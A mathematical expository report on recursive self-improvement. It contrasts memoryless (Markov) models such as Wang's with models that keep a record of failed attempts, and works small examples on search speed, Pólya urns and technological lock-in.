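# Self-improvement with memory: what memoryless models of recursive self-improvement leave out

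## What a memoryless model of self-improvement assumes

In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements also make it better at improving itself further. A chess program that learns to play better does not qualify, because skill at chess does not make it a better learner. A program that gets better at writing programs might qualify, because the next program it writes can be its own successor. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a practical test for present-day systems, which is whether a modification the system retains changes how it produces the next improvement.

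To calculate how fast self-improvement runs, we have to decide what each step depends on. The simplest choice is the current system alone. Each program produces the next, and how the current program came about makes no difference. Mathematicians call such a model memoryless, or Markov, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Real self-improving systems can instead keep a record of what they changed, why, and what happened, and read it before the next attempt. Writing out one memoryless model in full, along with the older arguments that shaped it, helps show what is lost by leaving out this record.

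### Good's machine and Chalmers's chain

The idea that machines might build better machines goes back at least to John von Neumann. In the late 1940s he began to ask how an automaton could reproduce itself, and he came to think that an automaton above a critical size can build one more complex than itself, while one below that size can build only simpler ones (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

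The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He also thought that a machine with human methods of recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence. But he discussed memory as part of what makes a single machine clever, and did not ask whether one designer passes on to the next a list of the designs that failed.

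Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an explicit chain. AI₁ is the first system more intelligent than any human, and AI₀ is its creator. From AI₁ on, each AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed margin. The chain continues as long as increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, a condition Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

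His formal version drops the word "intelligence". Let $G$ measure any capacity, programming ability for instance, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest value of $G$ among the systems that $x$ is able to create. Suppose the first system exceeds its makers by a factor $\delta$, and suppose $G'$ rises at least in proportion to $G$. Then

$$G(\text{AI}_{n+1}) \ge \delta\, G(\text{AI}_n),$$

and a hundredfold increase takes at most $\log_\delta 100$ links, which for $\delta = 1.1$ comes to 49. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and the halving goes on, the whole chain levels off about 21% above where it started.

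The two cases end very differently, but both assume that $G'(x)$ depends only on $x$. Two systems with the same $G'$ have the same prospects, even if one came after a thousand failed designs and the other was a lucky first guess. The argument allows AIₙ to inherit its ancestors' notes but doesn't use them, because Chalmers was arguing about what each system is capable of, not how long it must search to find a better successor.

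### Wang's model

A model of the search has to say what happens when an attempt fails. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, supplied one small enough to solve exactly. Wenyi Wang, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, complained that much of the existing work was philosophical and lacked a clear formulation. His own definition has three ingredients:

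- a finite set $P$ of programs, each of which can produce programs in $P$;
- a score $S$ on those programs, where lower is better;
- a rule for moving from one program to the next. The current program $p$ proposes some $p'$. If $p'$ has a better score than $p$, it replaces $p$. Otherwise $p$ stays.

A generation is one round in which the program proposes a change to itself and the change is accepted or rejected. A change is accepted only if it makes the program better, a rule that the literature on search algorithms calls elitist. The process is recursive because the model has no separate, fixed improver, so an accepted change also replaces the program that makes the next proposal.

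Wang wrote that a general definition should let the system draw on the history of the entire process when it proposes a new program, but for simplicity he assumed that "the way a program generates a new program is independent of the history". Each program $p$ therefore has a fixed probability $q_p(p')$ of proposing each program $p'$, no matter how many attempts have come before.

His example has four programs. The table's middle columns give the odds of each proposal, and the last column gives the score that Wang's construction produces.

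| Current program | proposes $p_1$ | proposes $p_2$ | proposes $p_3$ | proposes $p_4$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ (the best) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| $p_2$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4/3 |
| $p_3$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8/3 |
| $p_4$ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | about 3.06 |

A run might start at $p_3$, which proposes $p_4$. $p_4$ is worse, so nothing changes. Then $p_3$ proposes $p_2$, which is better and replaces it. $p_2$ proposes $p_1$, and the process is finished because no proposal can beat $p_1$.

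### The score as a waiting time

The score is meant to measure how good a program is at leading to good programs. Wang uses the expected number of generations until the system reaches the best program. This looks circular, because the score determines which proposals the system accepts, and the accepted proposals determine the expected number of generations.

Wang avoids this circularity by scoring the programs one at a time, starting with the best. At first $p_1$ has score 0 and every other program has score infinity, so the only proposal any program accepts is $p_1$. $p_2$ proposes $p_1$ with probability 0.75, so it takes $1/0.75 = 4/3$ generations on average to reach it. $p_3$ takes 4 generations on average, and $p_4$ never reaches $p_1$ because it never proposes it. Since $p_2$ has the shortest expected time, Wang fixes its score at 4/3.

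Now $p_2$ counts as an improvement for the programs that have no score yet. Half of $p_3$'s proposals are improvements, so it takes 2 generations on average to find one, which is equally likely to be $p_1$ or $p_2$. That gives $2 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac43 = \tfrac83$. $p_4$ takes $1/0.58$, or about 1.72, generations on average to reach $p_2$, and adding the 4/3 from there gives about 3.06. $p_3$ has the smaller figure, so it comes next. $p_4$'s figure doesn't change, because $p_4$ never proposes $p_3$.

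In general, with both sums running over the programs $k$ that have a better score than $p$,

$$S(p) = \frac{1 + \sum_k q_p(k)\, S(k)}{\sum_k q_p(k)}.$$

Wang proves that this procedure yields a consistent score, meaning that a program with a worse score has a longer expected wait under the process the score defines. For the proof, suppose the procedure has just fixed the score of $p_i$, the program with the shortest expected wait of those remaining, and another remaining program has expected wait $E$. Allowing moves to $p_i$ changes $E$ into a weighted average of $E$ and $S(p_i)$. Since $S(p_i)$ was no larger than $E$, this average cannot be less than $S(p_i)$. The procedure therefore fixes scores in non-decreasing order, and no later step invalidates an earlier one.

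### Simulations, and what the score costs

Four programs are too few to learn much about speed, so Wang simulated larger random systems. He built ten for each size $n = 2, 4, 8, \ldots, 2^{20}$, the largest having a little over a million programs. In every system, the first program proposes all programs with equal probability. Each of the others proposes only from a random subset of 10 to 100 programs, with random weights. He then computed the expected number of generations to get from the first program to the best.

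That number grew roughly linearly with $\log_2 n$ (R² = 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect line), so each doubling of the number of programs added about the same number of generations. Guessing uniformly until the best program turns up would take about $n$ tries on average, so at the top of the range Wang's process is faster by orders of magnitude. Wang also ran one fixed system with $2^{20}$ programs 100 times, starting from the uniform proposer. Every run reached the best program, and the rank of the current program improved exponentially until the first run got there.

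Wang acknowledges that computing the score beforehand, as he did, takes more time than trying every program in turn to find the best. The computation even has to start from the best program, which is what the system is looking for. The logarithmic figure therefore counts generations for a system that has already been given exact distances to the goal. It shows that a memoryless process can be fast with such a score, but not how a real system would get one. Wang suggested judging programs on design tasks that can be checked. He added that a practical score might be biased, noisy or inconsistent, and left that case to others.

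The precomputed score is connected to the missing history, though Wang does not draw the connection. A system without such a score has to estimate which programs are promising, and apart from what its designers built in, its evidence is how earlier attempts turned out. The score replaces knowledge that a working system would have to gather and store as it runs.

### The Markov property, and the attempt that leaves no trace

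The state of a model is whatever it uses to give the odds of the next step. Write $X_t$ for the state at time $t$. The model has the Markov property if

$$P(X_{t+1} = x \mid X_t, X_{t-1}, \dots, X_0) = P(X_{t+1} = x \mid X_t)$$

for every $x$ and every possible past. In words, once the present state is known, learning how the process got there does not change the odds of what comes next. In Wang's model the state is the current program. From $p$ the process moves to a better program $p'$ with probability $q_p(p')$ and stays at $p$ with whatever probability is left over. The odds also stay the same over time, which makes the chain homogeneous.

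Under the keep-only-if-better rule, rejecting a proposal leaves the current program unchanged. Since the current program is the model's whole state, the system keeps no record of the rejection. For example, $p_3$ proposes $p_4$ one time in four. If it evaluates $p_4$ and finds it worse, the chance that it proposes $p_4$ again in the next generation is still one in four, however many times $p_4$ has already failed. These repeats are wasted because the current program's score can never fall under this rule, so a candidate that failed once will fail every time.

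In the example, a system going from $p_3$ to $p_1$ makes one or two useful moves with equal probability, so 1.5 on average. The expected total is 8/3 generations, about 2.67, so about 1.17 generations, or 44% of the total, produce no change. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because a system that doesn't know in advance that $p_4$ is worse has to try it once to find out. The rest comes from retrying rejected candidates. A system that never retried them would reach $p_1$ sooner on average from each of the other three programs.

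Comments in a program's source code can record successes in this model, but not failures. A program with a comment added is another member of $P$, and an accepted program can hold any amount of information about its ancestors. But to record a failure with a comment such as "tried $p_4$, no good", the system would have to replace the current program with an annotated copy, and the rule permits that only if the copy has a better score. The model therefore has no way to store rejections, which are the most common event in a long search.

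Fixed odds can also make the model too optimistic. Because $q_p$ never changes, a program that has failed a hundred times in a row is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as it was on the first. In practice, a hundred failures would be a reason to suspect that the system has run out of good ideas. A separate problem is that a system that never accepts a worse program can get stuck at a local optimum. Chalmers briefly addressed this problem, answering that designers can jump to different kinds of designs as well as improve a design step by step.

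As future work, Wang suggested extending the model by "embedding histories" in the step that produces a new program. *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020), a preprint that follows his wording closely, lists such a model among its contributions. It claims "good accuracy" for the model, but its abstract gives no figure.

### Putting the past into the state

Any process that depends on its history can be made memoryless by including the relevant history in its state. For example, a machine with two positions, A and E, might move to A next with probability 50% if it has ever been in A and 20% if it hasn't. The sequence of positions is not Markov, because a machine now in E may or may not have been in A before, so its position alone doesn't determine the odds. The process becomes Markov if the state also includes one bit recording whether the machine has ever been in A. The current position and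 bit then determine the probabilities of the next position and bit.

The same repair works for a self-improving system. Let $m_t$ be the stored record and take the pair $(p_t, m_t)$, the augmented state. In each generation the system draws a candidate $c$ with odds $q(c \mid p_t, m_t)$, which may now depend on the record. The score decides whether $c$ replaces $p_t$. A fixed rule then updates the record:

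$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, p_t, c, \text{result}).$$

The next program and memory depend only on the current program and memory and the new draw, so the pair is Markov even where the program alone is not. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) proves a statement of this form for a general decision process whose controller has a memory. The proof uses the fact that the outside state's transition probabilities don't depend on the memory once the action is given, and the fact that the update rule uniquely determines the next memory.

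Builders of current systems use this construction explicitly. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent built around a language model with fixed weights. The agent learns only through its library of skills, which are files of instructions and code that it rewrites after failures. The probabilities of its next action depend on that library, so the task state $s$ alone is not Markov. The paper recovers the Markov property by defining the state as $x = (s, \mathcal{M})$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the library. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the update equations likewise make the next harness (the code and prompts around the model) depend on both the current harness and the stored record of attempts.

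The repair only requires the state to include what can affect the odds at later steps, not everything on the disk. A log that no later step reads can be left out. *MMLA-RSI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines the state as numerical policy settings and an authoritative memory, and counts a memory update as adaptation when a later attempt reads it.

### Which summary is enough

Any system can be described as memoryless if its state includes its whole history, so whether it counts as memoryless depends partly on how someone has chosen to describe it. A more useful question is how little of the past the state can include and still predict the future. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, posed this question for learning agents in general, looking for a function $\Phi$ that compresses a history $h$ into a state $\Phi(h)$ from which the future is still predictable.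 The present board is enough for chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the positions of objects at two successive moments are enough for classical physics, and the counts of each outcome are enough for repeated independent trials with unknown odds, such as a clinical trial. The complete history, $\Phi(h) = h$, is "always sufficient but not very useful", because an agent can hardly learn anything from it. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) explains that the space of histories is huge and no history ever repeats, so there are no frequencies to estimate.

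In Wang's example, the chain on programs has 4 states. Adding the set of rejected candidates to the state gives up to $4 \times 2^4 = 64$ pairs of program and set, although the process can reach only some of them. With a million programs, the number of possible sets has more than 300,000 digits.

Hutter also worked an example in which the right amount of history is known. A source produces fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the reward at each moment is twice the previous flip plus the current one. The candidate summaries are windows holding the last $k$ flips. He charges each summary the number of bits it takes to encode the resulting states and rewards, including the cost of learning their odds. For 1,000 flips his formulas give these totals:

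| Window $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in bits | 2,015 | 2,036 | 1,096 | 1,279 | 1,859 | 3,701 |

A window of one flip is slightly worse than no memory. A window of two flips contains all the relevant information, and the loss drops by almost half. Longer windows add no information about the reward, but they split the same experience over more states, so the agent sees each state less often. At five flips, the loss is greater than with no memory. With much more data, the penalty for an overlong window shrinks relative to the total loss, but a self-improving system that must run a full evaluation at every generation rarely has that much data.

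For self-improvement, these are the main candidates for the record:

- A set of rejected candidates. In Wang's model this is all a system needs to avoid repeating itself, since scores are exact and a failed candidate never becomes acceptable later.
- A window of the last $k$ attempts. It has a fixed size, and it permits a repeat as soon as the earlier failure has dropped out of the window.
- An archive of earlier versions from which new ones can start. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes two systems of coding agents that edit their own code in this way: the Darwin Gödel Machine, with a growing tree of agents and the traces of their evaluations, and the Huxley Gödel Machine, which decides whether to test an existing agent or create a new one partly from the total number of tests so far.
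- A belief about what works, meaning a set of hypotheses that the system revises after each result. A finite history usually leaves several hypotheses standing that agree on everything observed and disagree elsewhere, and for that reason *Memento 3* (2026) maintains several models of its environment in parallel, all of them answerable to the same history.
- A delayed value. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) a gain in capability returns as higher research productivity only after a delay $\tau$, so the present level of capability does not fix the present rate of progress, and the state has to include the path of capability over the last $\tau$ units of time.

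## Four small calculations with and without memory

The four calculations below can be done by hand and show the errors a model can make when it leaves out the record. A memoryless model can underestimate the rate of improvement, rank two programs in the wrong order, or overestimate the rate of improvement. It can also fail to show that two identical systems may end up very different. The arithmetic is this report's own except where a source is named. A step means one generation.

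### Never trying the same program twice

We add one rule to Wang's four-program example: the system never proposes a program it has already seen, whether it rejected that program or previously ran it. The remaining programs keep their relative odds of being proposed.

Suppose the system starts from $p_3$, which proposes all four programs with equal probability. The system has already seen $p_3$, so $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$ remain, with probability 1/3 each.

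- If the proposal is $p_1$, the search ends after 1 step.
- If it is $p_2$, the system accepts it. $p_2$ only ever proposes $p_1$ and $p_3$, and the system has seen $p_3$, so the next proposal must be $p_1$. That makes 2 steps.
- If it is $p_4$, the system rejects it, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ remain at even odds. The search then ends at step 2 or step 3, so it takes 2.5 steps on average.

The expected total is

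$$\frac{1 + 2 + 2.5}{3} = \frac{11}{6} \approx 1.83,$$

compared with 8/3, or about 2.67, in the memoryless model. From $p_4$ the first proposal has to be $p_2$, because the only other program $p_4$ proposes is itself. $p_2$ then proposes $p_1$ three times in four. Otherwise it proposes $p_3$, which the system rejects, and $p_1$ comes next. The total is $1 + 1.25 = 2.25$ steps instead of about 3.06. A system that starts at $p_2$ takes 1.25 steps instead of 1.33.

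Only part of this saving comes from memory. Programs in Wang's example can propose exact copies of themselves, which takes up a quarter of $p_3$'s proposals and 42% of $p_4$'s. A system can avoid this without a record, because the current program is part of its present state. A memoryless system that never proposes its current program takes 13/6 steps from $p_3$ and 7/3 from $p_4$. The record therefore accounts for two fifths of the saving from $p_3$, but from $p_4$ it saves only a twelfth of a step out of a total of about 0.81.

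Starting from $p_3$, the record saves a third of a step. Half of that saving comes from not retrying $p_4$ after it fails, and the other half comes from $p_2$ not proposing $p_3$, the program it has just replaced. The second half requires each program to pass its record on to its successor, so the system would lose that saving if it wiped the record after every accepted change.

With or without the record, $p_2$ is closest to the target, followed by $p_3$ and then $p_4$. In other examples, adding the record changes the order.

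### A ranking that reverses

Suppose programs $A$ and $B$ search for the same target. $A$ proposes the target with probability 0.2 and one particular useless program with probability 0.8. $B$ proposes the target with probability 0.25 and each of 75 useless programs with probability 0.01.

Without memory, $A$ takes $1/0.2 = 5$ steps on average and $B$ takes $1/0.25 = 4$. Wang's score would rank $B$ first. Under the keep-only-if-better rule, a system running $A$ would switch to $B$ if it found $B$, and would never switch back.

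Now forbid repeats. $A$ can fail only once, so it takes 1 step with probability 0.2 and 2 steps with probability 0.8, which averages 1.8. $B$ might fail up to 75 times, and to find its average we need to know how many useless programs come up before the target. The rule is that if a system draws items without repeats, with odds proportional to weights $w$, then it draws item $i$ before item $j$ with probability

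$$\frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

This rule follows from a construction in *Weighted sampling without replacement* (2016), which turns a sequence of draws with repeats into a draw without repeats by striking out every item that has appeared before. Striking out repeats never changes which of two items appears first, so we can ignore every draw except those of $i$ and $j$. The first of these is $i$ with the probability above. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim (2023), in *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library*, get the same rule by giving each item an independent random alarm clock whose rate equals the item's weight. The items are drawn in the order their clocks ring, and which of two clocks rings first does not depend on the other clocks.

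For $B$, each of the 75 useless programs comes before the target with probability $0.01/0.26 = 1/26$. On average, $75/26 \approx 2.88$ of them come first, and the target adds one more step, for a total of about 3.88. The same calculation for $A$ gives $1 + 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 1.8$ steps, so $A$ is now better by more than two steps.

For each program, the gap between the two averages is the average number of steps it wastes on repeats: 3.2 for $A$ and about 0.12 for $B$. $A$ keeps proposing the same bad idea, so a record helps it a lot, while $B$ almost never repeats itself before it finds the target. Chatterjee and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast: for long lists of items, the difference between $k$ draws with repeats and $k$ draws without them depends on the number of pairs of draws times the probability that two draws coincide. That probability is 0.68 for $A$ and 0.07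 for $B$. In one of their examples, one item has probability 1/2 and the rest share the other half equally, and the two kinds of draw still differ after only two draws, however long the list gets.

The reversal can be much more extreme. If $A$ proposed the target with probability 0.01 and its one useless program with probability 0.99, it would take 100 steps in the memoryless model, 25 times as many as $B$. With a record, it would take 1.99 steps, about half as many as $B$.

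A program's rank also depends on what is already in the record. Once $A$ has failed, its next proposal is certain to be the target, so its expected wait drops from 1.8 steps to 1. In the memoryless model it would still be 5. A correct score for a system with memory must therefore apply to the augmented state of program and record rather than to $A$ alone.

The definition of a repeat also matters. Suppose $B$'s 75 useless programs all share one flaw, which the system can identify after a single failure and avoid from then on. The 75 programs then behave like one program with probability 0.75, and $B$ takes 1.75 steps, slightly fewer than $A$. So an improver that rarely proposes exactly the same thing twice gains little from a list of failed candidates, but it could gain a lot from a record of why they failed.

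### An approach with an unknown success rate

In both examples the system's odds were fixed and known, and the system used its record only to rule out options. Usually nobody knows the odds in advance. Suppose a system is trying an approach, such as one way of rewriting its own search code, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability $q$. The system doesn't know $q$, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Since the average value of $q$ is 1/2, a memoryless model might use a fixed success rate of 1/2.

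For the first attempt this makes no difference. For a run of attempts it makes a large one. With a fixed rate of 1/2, the chance of ten failures in a row is $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$. With an unknown rate, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^n \, dq = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is 1/11 for ten failures, about 93 times as likely.

A run of failures is evidence that $q$ is low. After $n$ straight failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is $1/(n+2)$. After ten failures, that chance is 1/12, while in the fixed-rate model it is still 1/2.

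The average waits differ even more. The expected number of steps until the first success is the sum, over $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, of the probability that the first $n$ attempts all fail. This sum is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ for the fixed rate and $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ for the unknown rate. The second sum grows without limit, so a system that sticks with one such approach until it works has an infinite expected wait.

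A typical wait is still short. Half of all approaches succeed on the first attempt, and 99% succeed within 99. The average is infinite because of the rare approaches that almost never work. Approaches with $q$ between 0.1 and 1 contribute about 2.3 steps to the average, those between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute another 2.3, and each tenfold band below that adds the same amount.

The cure is cheap. If the system drops an approach after one failure and draws a fresh one at random, every attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and the average wait is 2 steps. More patience makes the wait longer, but only slowly. A system that gives each approach up to $k$ attempts spends $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ steps on each one on average, and each one succeeds with probability $k/(k+1)$. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the average total:

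| Failures before the system drops an approach | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | never drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to the first success | 2 | 2.25 | 3.2 | 5.2 | infinite |

This requires remembering only how many times the current approach has failed, but it assumes an endless supply of new approaches that need no setup. If setting up each approach, including the first, counts as five steps, then dropping an approach after one failure takes 12 steps on average. The best policy is to drop it after seven failures, which takes about 8.7 steps.

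Language models solving maths problems show a similar pattern. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined data from models in Pythia, a family of open language models, that made many independent attempts at each of 128 problems. On any single problem, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail falls exponentially with $k$, as expected for a fixed success rate. The average of this chance over all the problems falls much more slowly, as a power of $k$.

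Schaeffer and colleagues show that problems with very low success rates cause this. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like $q^{b-1}$, the average failure rate falls like $k^{-b}$. They also prove the converse, under mild conditions. A uniform spread of rates corresponds to $b = 1$ and matches the $1/(n+1)$ above. Summing $k^{-b}$ over $k$ shows that the expected wait is finite only if $b$ is greater than 1. The hidden differences in their data are between problems, while those in the calculation here are between approaches to one problem, so the data support the general mechanism but don't tell us how the success rates of approaches are spread. A uniform spread is probably generous, since most of the distributions in the data had a maximum such as 0.01 or 0.1.

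### Hidden differences that look like memory

No attempt in those data had any information about earlier attempts. Yet when all the problems are pooled, one that has already been tried ten times without success is less likely to be solved on the next attempt than a new one. In the calculation above, the chance of success likewise drops from 1/2 for a new approach to 1/12 after ten failures, although each approach's $q$ stays the same. Good approaches are more likely to succeed and drop out in each round, so those still failing after ten rounds are mostly bad.

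Economists have long had to deal with this confusion. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, for two possible reasons. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) calls it true state dependence when the experience itself changes a person's later odds, and spurious state dependence when people simply differ in lasting, unmeasured ways. The paper illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means the event happens. In the spurious case, each person has an urn with a different mix and puts every ball back, so the mix never changes. In the true case, everyone starts with the same urn, and each red draw adds more red balls. In both cases, people who drew red in the past are more likely to draw red next.

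Real data can contain both effects. Heckman studied the employment of married women and found that, past the childbearing years, having worked before raised the odds of working now, even after he allowed for hidden differences between the women. Methods that handled those differences poorly greatly overstated the effect. His basic precaution was to give each person a separate baseline, so that people were compared with their own past. In a self-improving system, this means comparing an approach's later attempts with its own earlier ones, not with those of other approaches.

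The distinction affects what the system should do next. If the failures themselves lower an approach's odds of success, for instance because each failed edit leaves the code messier, restoring an earlier version will help. If the approach was bad from the start, restoring one won't help, and the system should try a different approach.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, one of the simplest models with real memory, shows why comparing an approach with its own past isn't always enough. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The colours can stand for two equally good directions for a system to develop, say better search tools and better tests. Each success in one direction makes the next success more likely to be in that direction too, perhaps because the system now has more tools and notes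 for that kind of work.

After two draws, the chance of two reds is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. If the draws were independent, the probabilities would be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The pattern continues: after $n$ draws, every possible number of reds from 0 to $n$ has the same probability, $1/(n+1)$. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate textbook, proves this and admits that it looks surprising at first, since positive feedback might seem to favour lopsided results. To see why it holds, note that any particular sequence with $k$ reds has probability

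$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

whatever order the colours come in. There are $\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$ such sequences, and the product is $1/(n+1)$.

As the draws continue, the share of red settles to a random limit, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives this as the main result on the urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923. With independent draws at even odds, the share always settles at one half.

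The difference is already large after 100 draws. In the urn, the split is no more uneven than 60–40 in 21 cases out of 101, or about 21% of the time, compared with 96% for independent draws. One colour gets at least 90 of the 100 draws about 22% of the time in the urn, and practically never with independent draws.

Most of this comes from the first few draws. The probability that one colour comes up at least eight times in the first ten draws is 6/11, or 55%, compared with 11% for independent draws. A colour that comes up exactly eight times in the first ten has about a 97% chance of making up more than half of the balls in the long run. Nothing about the two directions predicts which one will end up with the majority.

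The chance that the first ten balls are all black is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdots \tfrac{10}{11} = \tfrac1{11}$, the same as the chance of ten straight failures with an unknown success rate above. As Pemantle explains, the urn's draws have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias is fixed, unknown and uniformly distributed. No amount of observation can therefore distinguish the urn, where every draw changes the later odds, from the coin, where nothing changes. Heckman's urn with true state dependence avoids this problem because it adds balls only after red draws, so the odds of red keep rising within a single history.

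Telling a Pólya urn from a coin requires an intervention. Adding a red ball to the urn by hand makes later red draws more likely, while adding a success to the written record of a coin's flips doesn't affect the coin. The equivalent test for a self-improving system is to erase or edit its record and see whether its later behaviour changes.

To calculate the odds of the next draw from a Pólya urn, we need only the number of balls of each colour, not the order of the earlier draws.

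### How firmly a system locks in

Whether a system stays in a direction depends on how strongly success reinforces that direction. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general urn, in which the probability that the next ball is black can be any function of the current share of black balls. If the function is always 1/2, each draw is independent of the earlier ones. If it equals the current share, the result is Pólya's urn. The model therefore covers both cases above and those in between.

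With stronger reinforcement, one direction takes over completely. Pemantle discusses the case in which the chance of choosing each option is proportional to its share raised to a power greater than 1. Each option's share then tends to 0 or 1, depending on early luck. Even when one option has a built-in advantage, a worse one sometimes wins.

A small push the other way has the opposite effect in the long run. In an urn that the mathematician Bernard Friedman studied, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and some of the other colour. Even if it adds 1,000 of the first and only one of the second, the shares converge to one half. But they converge so slowly that a self-improving system putting a similarly tiny amount of effort into neglected directions might, in practice, stay locked in. The average imbalance after $n$ draws shrinks like $n^{-2/1001}$, so halving it takes more than $10^{150}$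 times as many draws. If each draw instead adds three balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, the imbalance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes only four times as many.

Lock-in also weakens if the reinforcement depends on results. Suppose the system adds a ball only when an attempt succeeds, and one direction succeeds with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. The system then eventually settles on the better direction, and Pemantle gives the chance of choosing the worse one after $n$ attempts as of the order of $n^{-(p-q)/p}$. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.4$ the exponent is $-0.2$, so cutting that chance by a factor of ten takes roughly 100,000 times as many attempts. Early luck would still affect the system's choices after a few hundred evaluations.

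### Arthur's competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, used processes of this kind to explain why one technology beats another. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an island where many people get cars at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else drives on that side too. Which side wins might depend on a few drivers' reactions, or on a dog running into the road.

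His formal model has two technologies and two equally common types of buyer, each of which naturally prefers a different technology. Buyers choose one after another in a random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, partly because experience with it leads to better versions. At first everyone buys what they naturally prefer, so one technology's lead over the other goes up or down by one at random with each purchase. When the lead is big enough to outweigh the natural preference of buyers who favor the trailing technology, they switch, and from then on every buyer chooses the leader.

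For example, if a natural preference is worth 9 units and each earlier adoption adds 2, a lead of five adoptions is worth 10, enough to outweigh the preference. If the two technologies start level, one of them gets five ahead after 25 purchases on average, and each is equally likely to be the leader.

Arthur concluded that the outcome in such markets may be inefficient even though every buyer chooses rationally, that small incentives may not be able to change it, that nobody can predict it from supply and demand alone, and that small early events don't average out. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse. With two mathematicians, Arthur extended the theory to a wide class of urns, called non-linear Pólya systems in *Path-dependent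 processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987).

Lock-in doesn't require chance. Arthur points out that if all buyers are alike, the first one picks whichever technology is initially better, that technology improves, and the other is never adopted. Say the first technology is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with each adoption, while the second starts at 9 and gains 2. Every buyer picks the first, and four buyers get $10 + 11 + 12 + 13 = 46$. If all four had picked the second, the total would have been $9 + 11 + 13 + 15 = 48$. A self-improving system that always works in the direction with the best immediate score makes the same mistake if work in a direction makes later work there more productive.

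Critics have objected that dependence on history is not a problem in itself. A critical discussion hosted by FindLaw stresses that economists use "lock-in" here to mean being stuck with something worse than an available alternative. By that standard, the plain Pólya urn has no lock-in, since its two directions are equally good and so is every split between them. A loss appears only when the directions differ in quality, or when a mixture of the two would be better than concentrating heavily on one.

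The table collects the main results. For the unknown success rate, the memoryless column uses a fixed rate of 1/2.

| Quantity | Memoryless model | Model with history |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's example, average steps from $p_2$ | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Wang's example, average steps from $p_3$ | 2.67 (2.17 without self-copies) | 1.83 |
| Wang's example, average steps from $p_4$ | 3.06 (2.33 without self-copies) | 2.25 |
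| Program $A$, average steps to the target | 5 | 1.8 |
| Program $B$, average steps to the target | 4 | 3.88 |
| Unknown success rate, chance of ten straight failures | 1/1024 | 1/11 |
| Unknown success rate, average steps if the system never drops the approach | 2 | infinite |
| Unknown success rate, average steps if it drops an approach after one failure | 2 | 2 |
| Two equal directions, chance that 100 draws split no more unevenly than 60–40 | 96% | 21% |
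| Two equal directions, chance that one gets at least 90 of 100 draws | practically 0 | 22% |

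## Theorems on how much memory speeds up a search

In the calculations above, a record saved one program 98 steps and another a twelfth of a step, depending on the odds we gave them. To find out how much memory can help in general, we need results that cover every strategy. Such results exist for black-box optimisation, where a searcher learns about a problem only by proposing candidates and receiving their scores. Each evaluation is one query.

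### Black-box complexity

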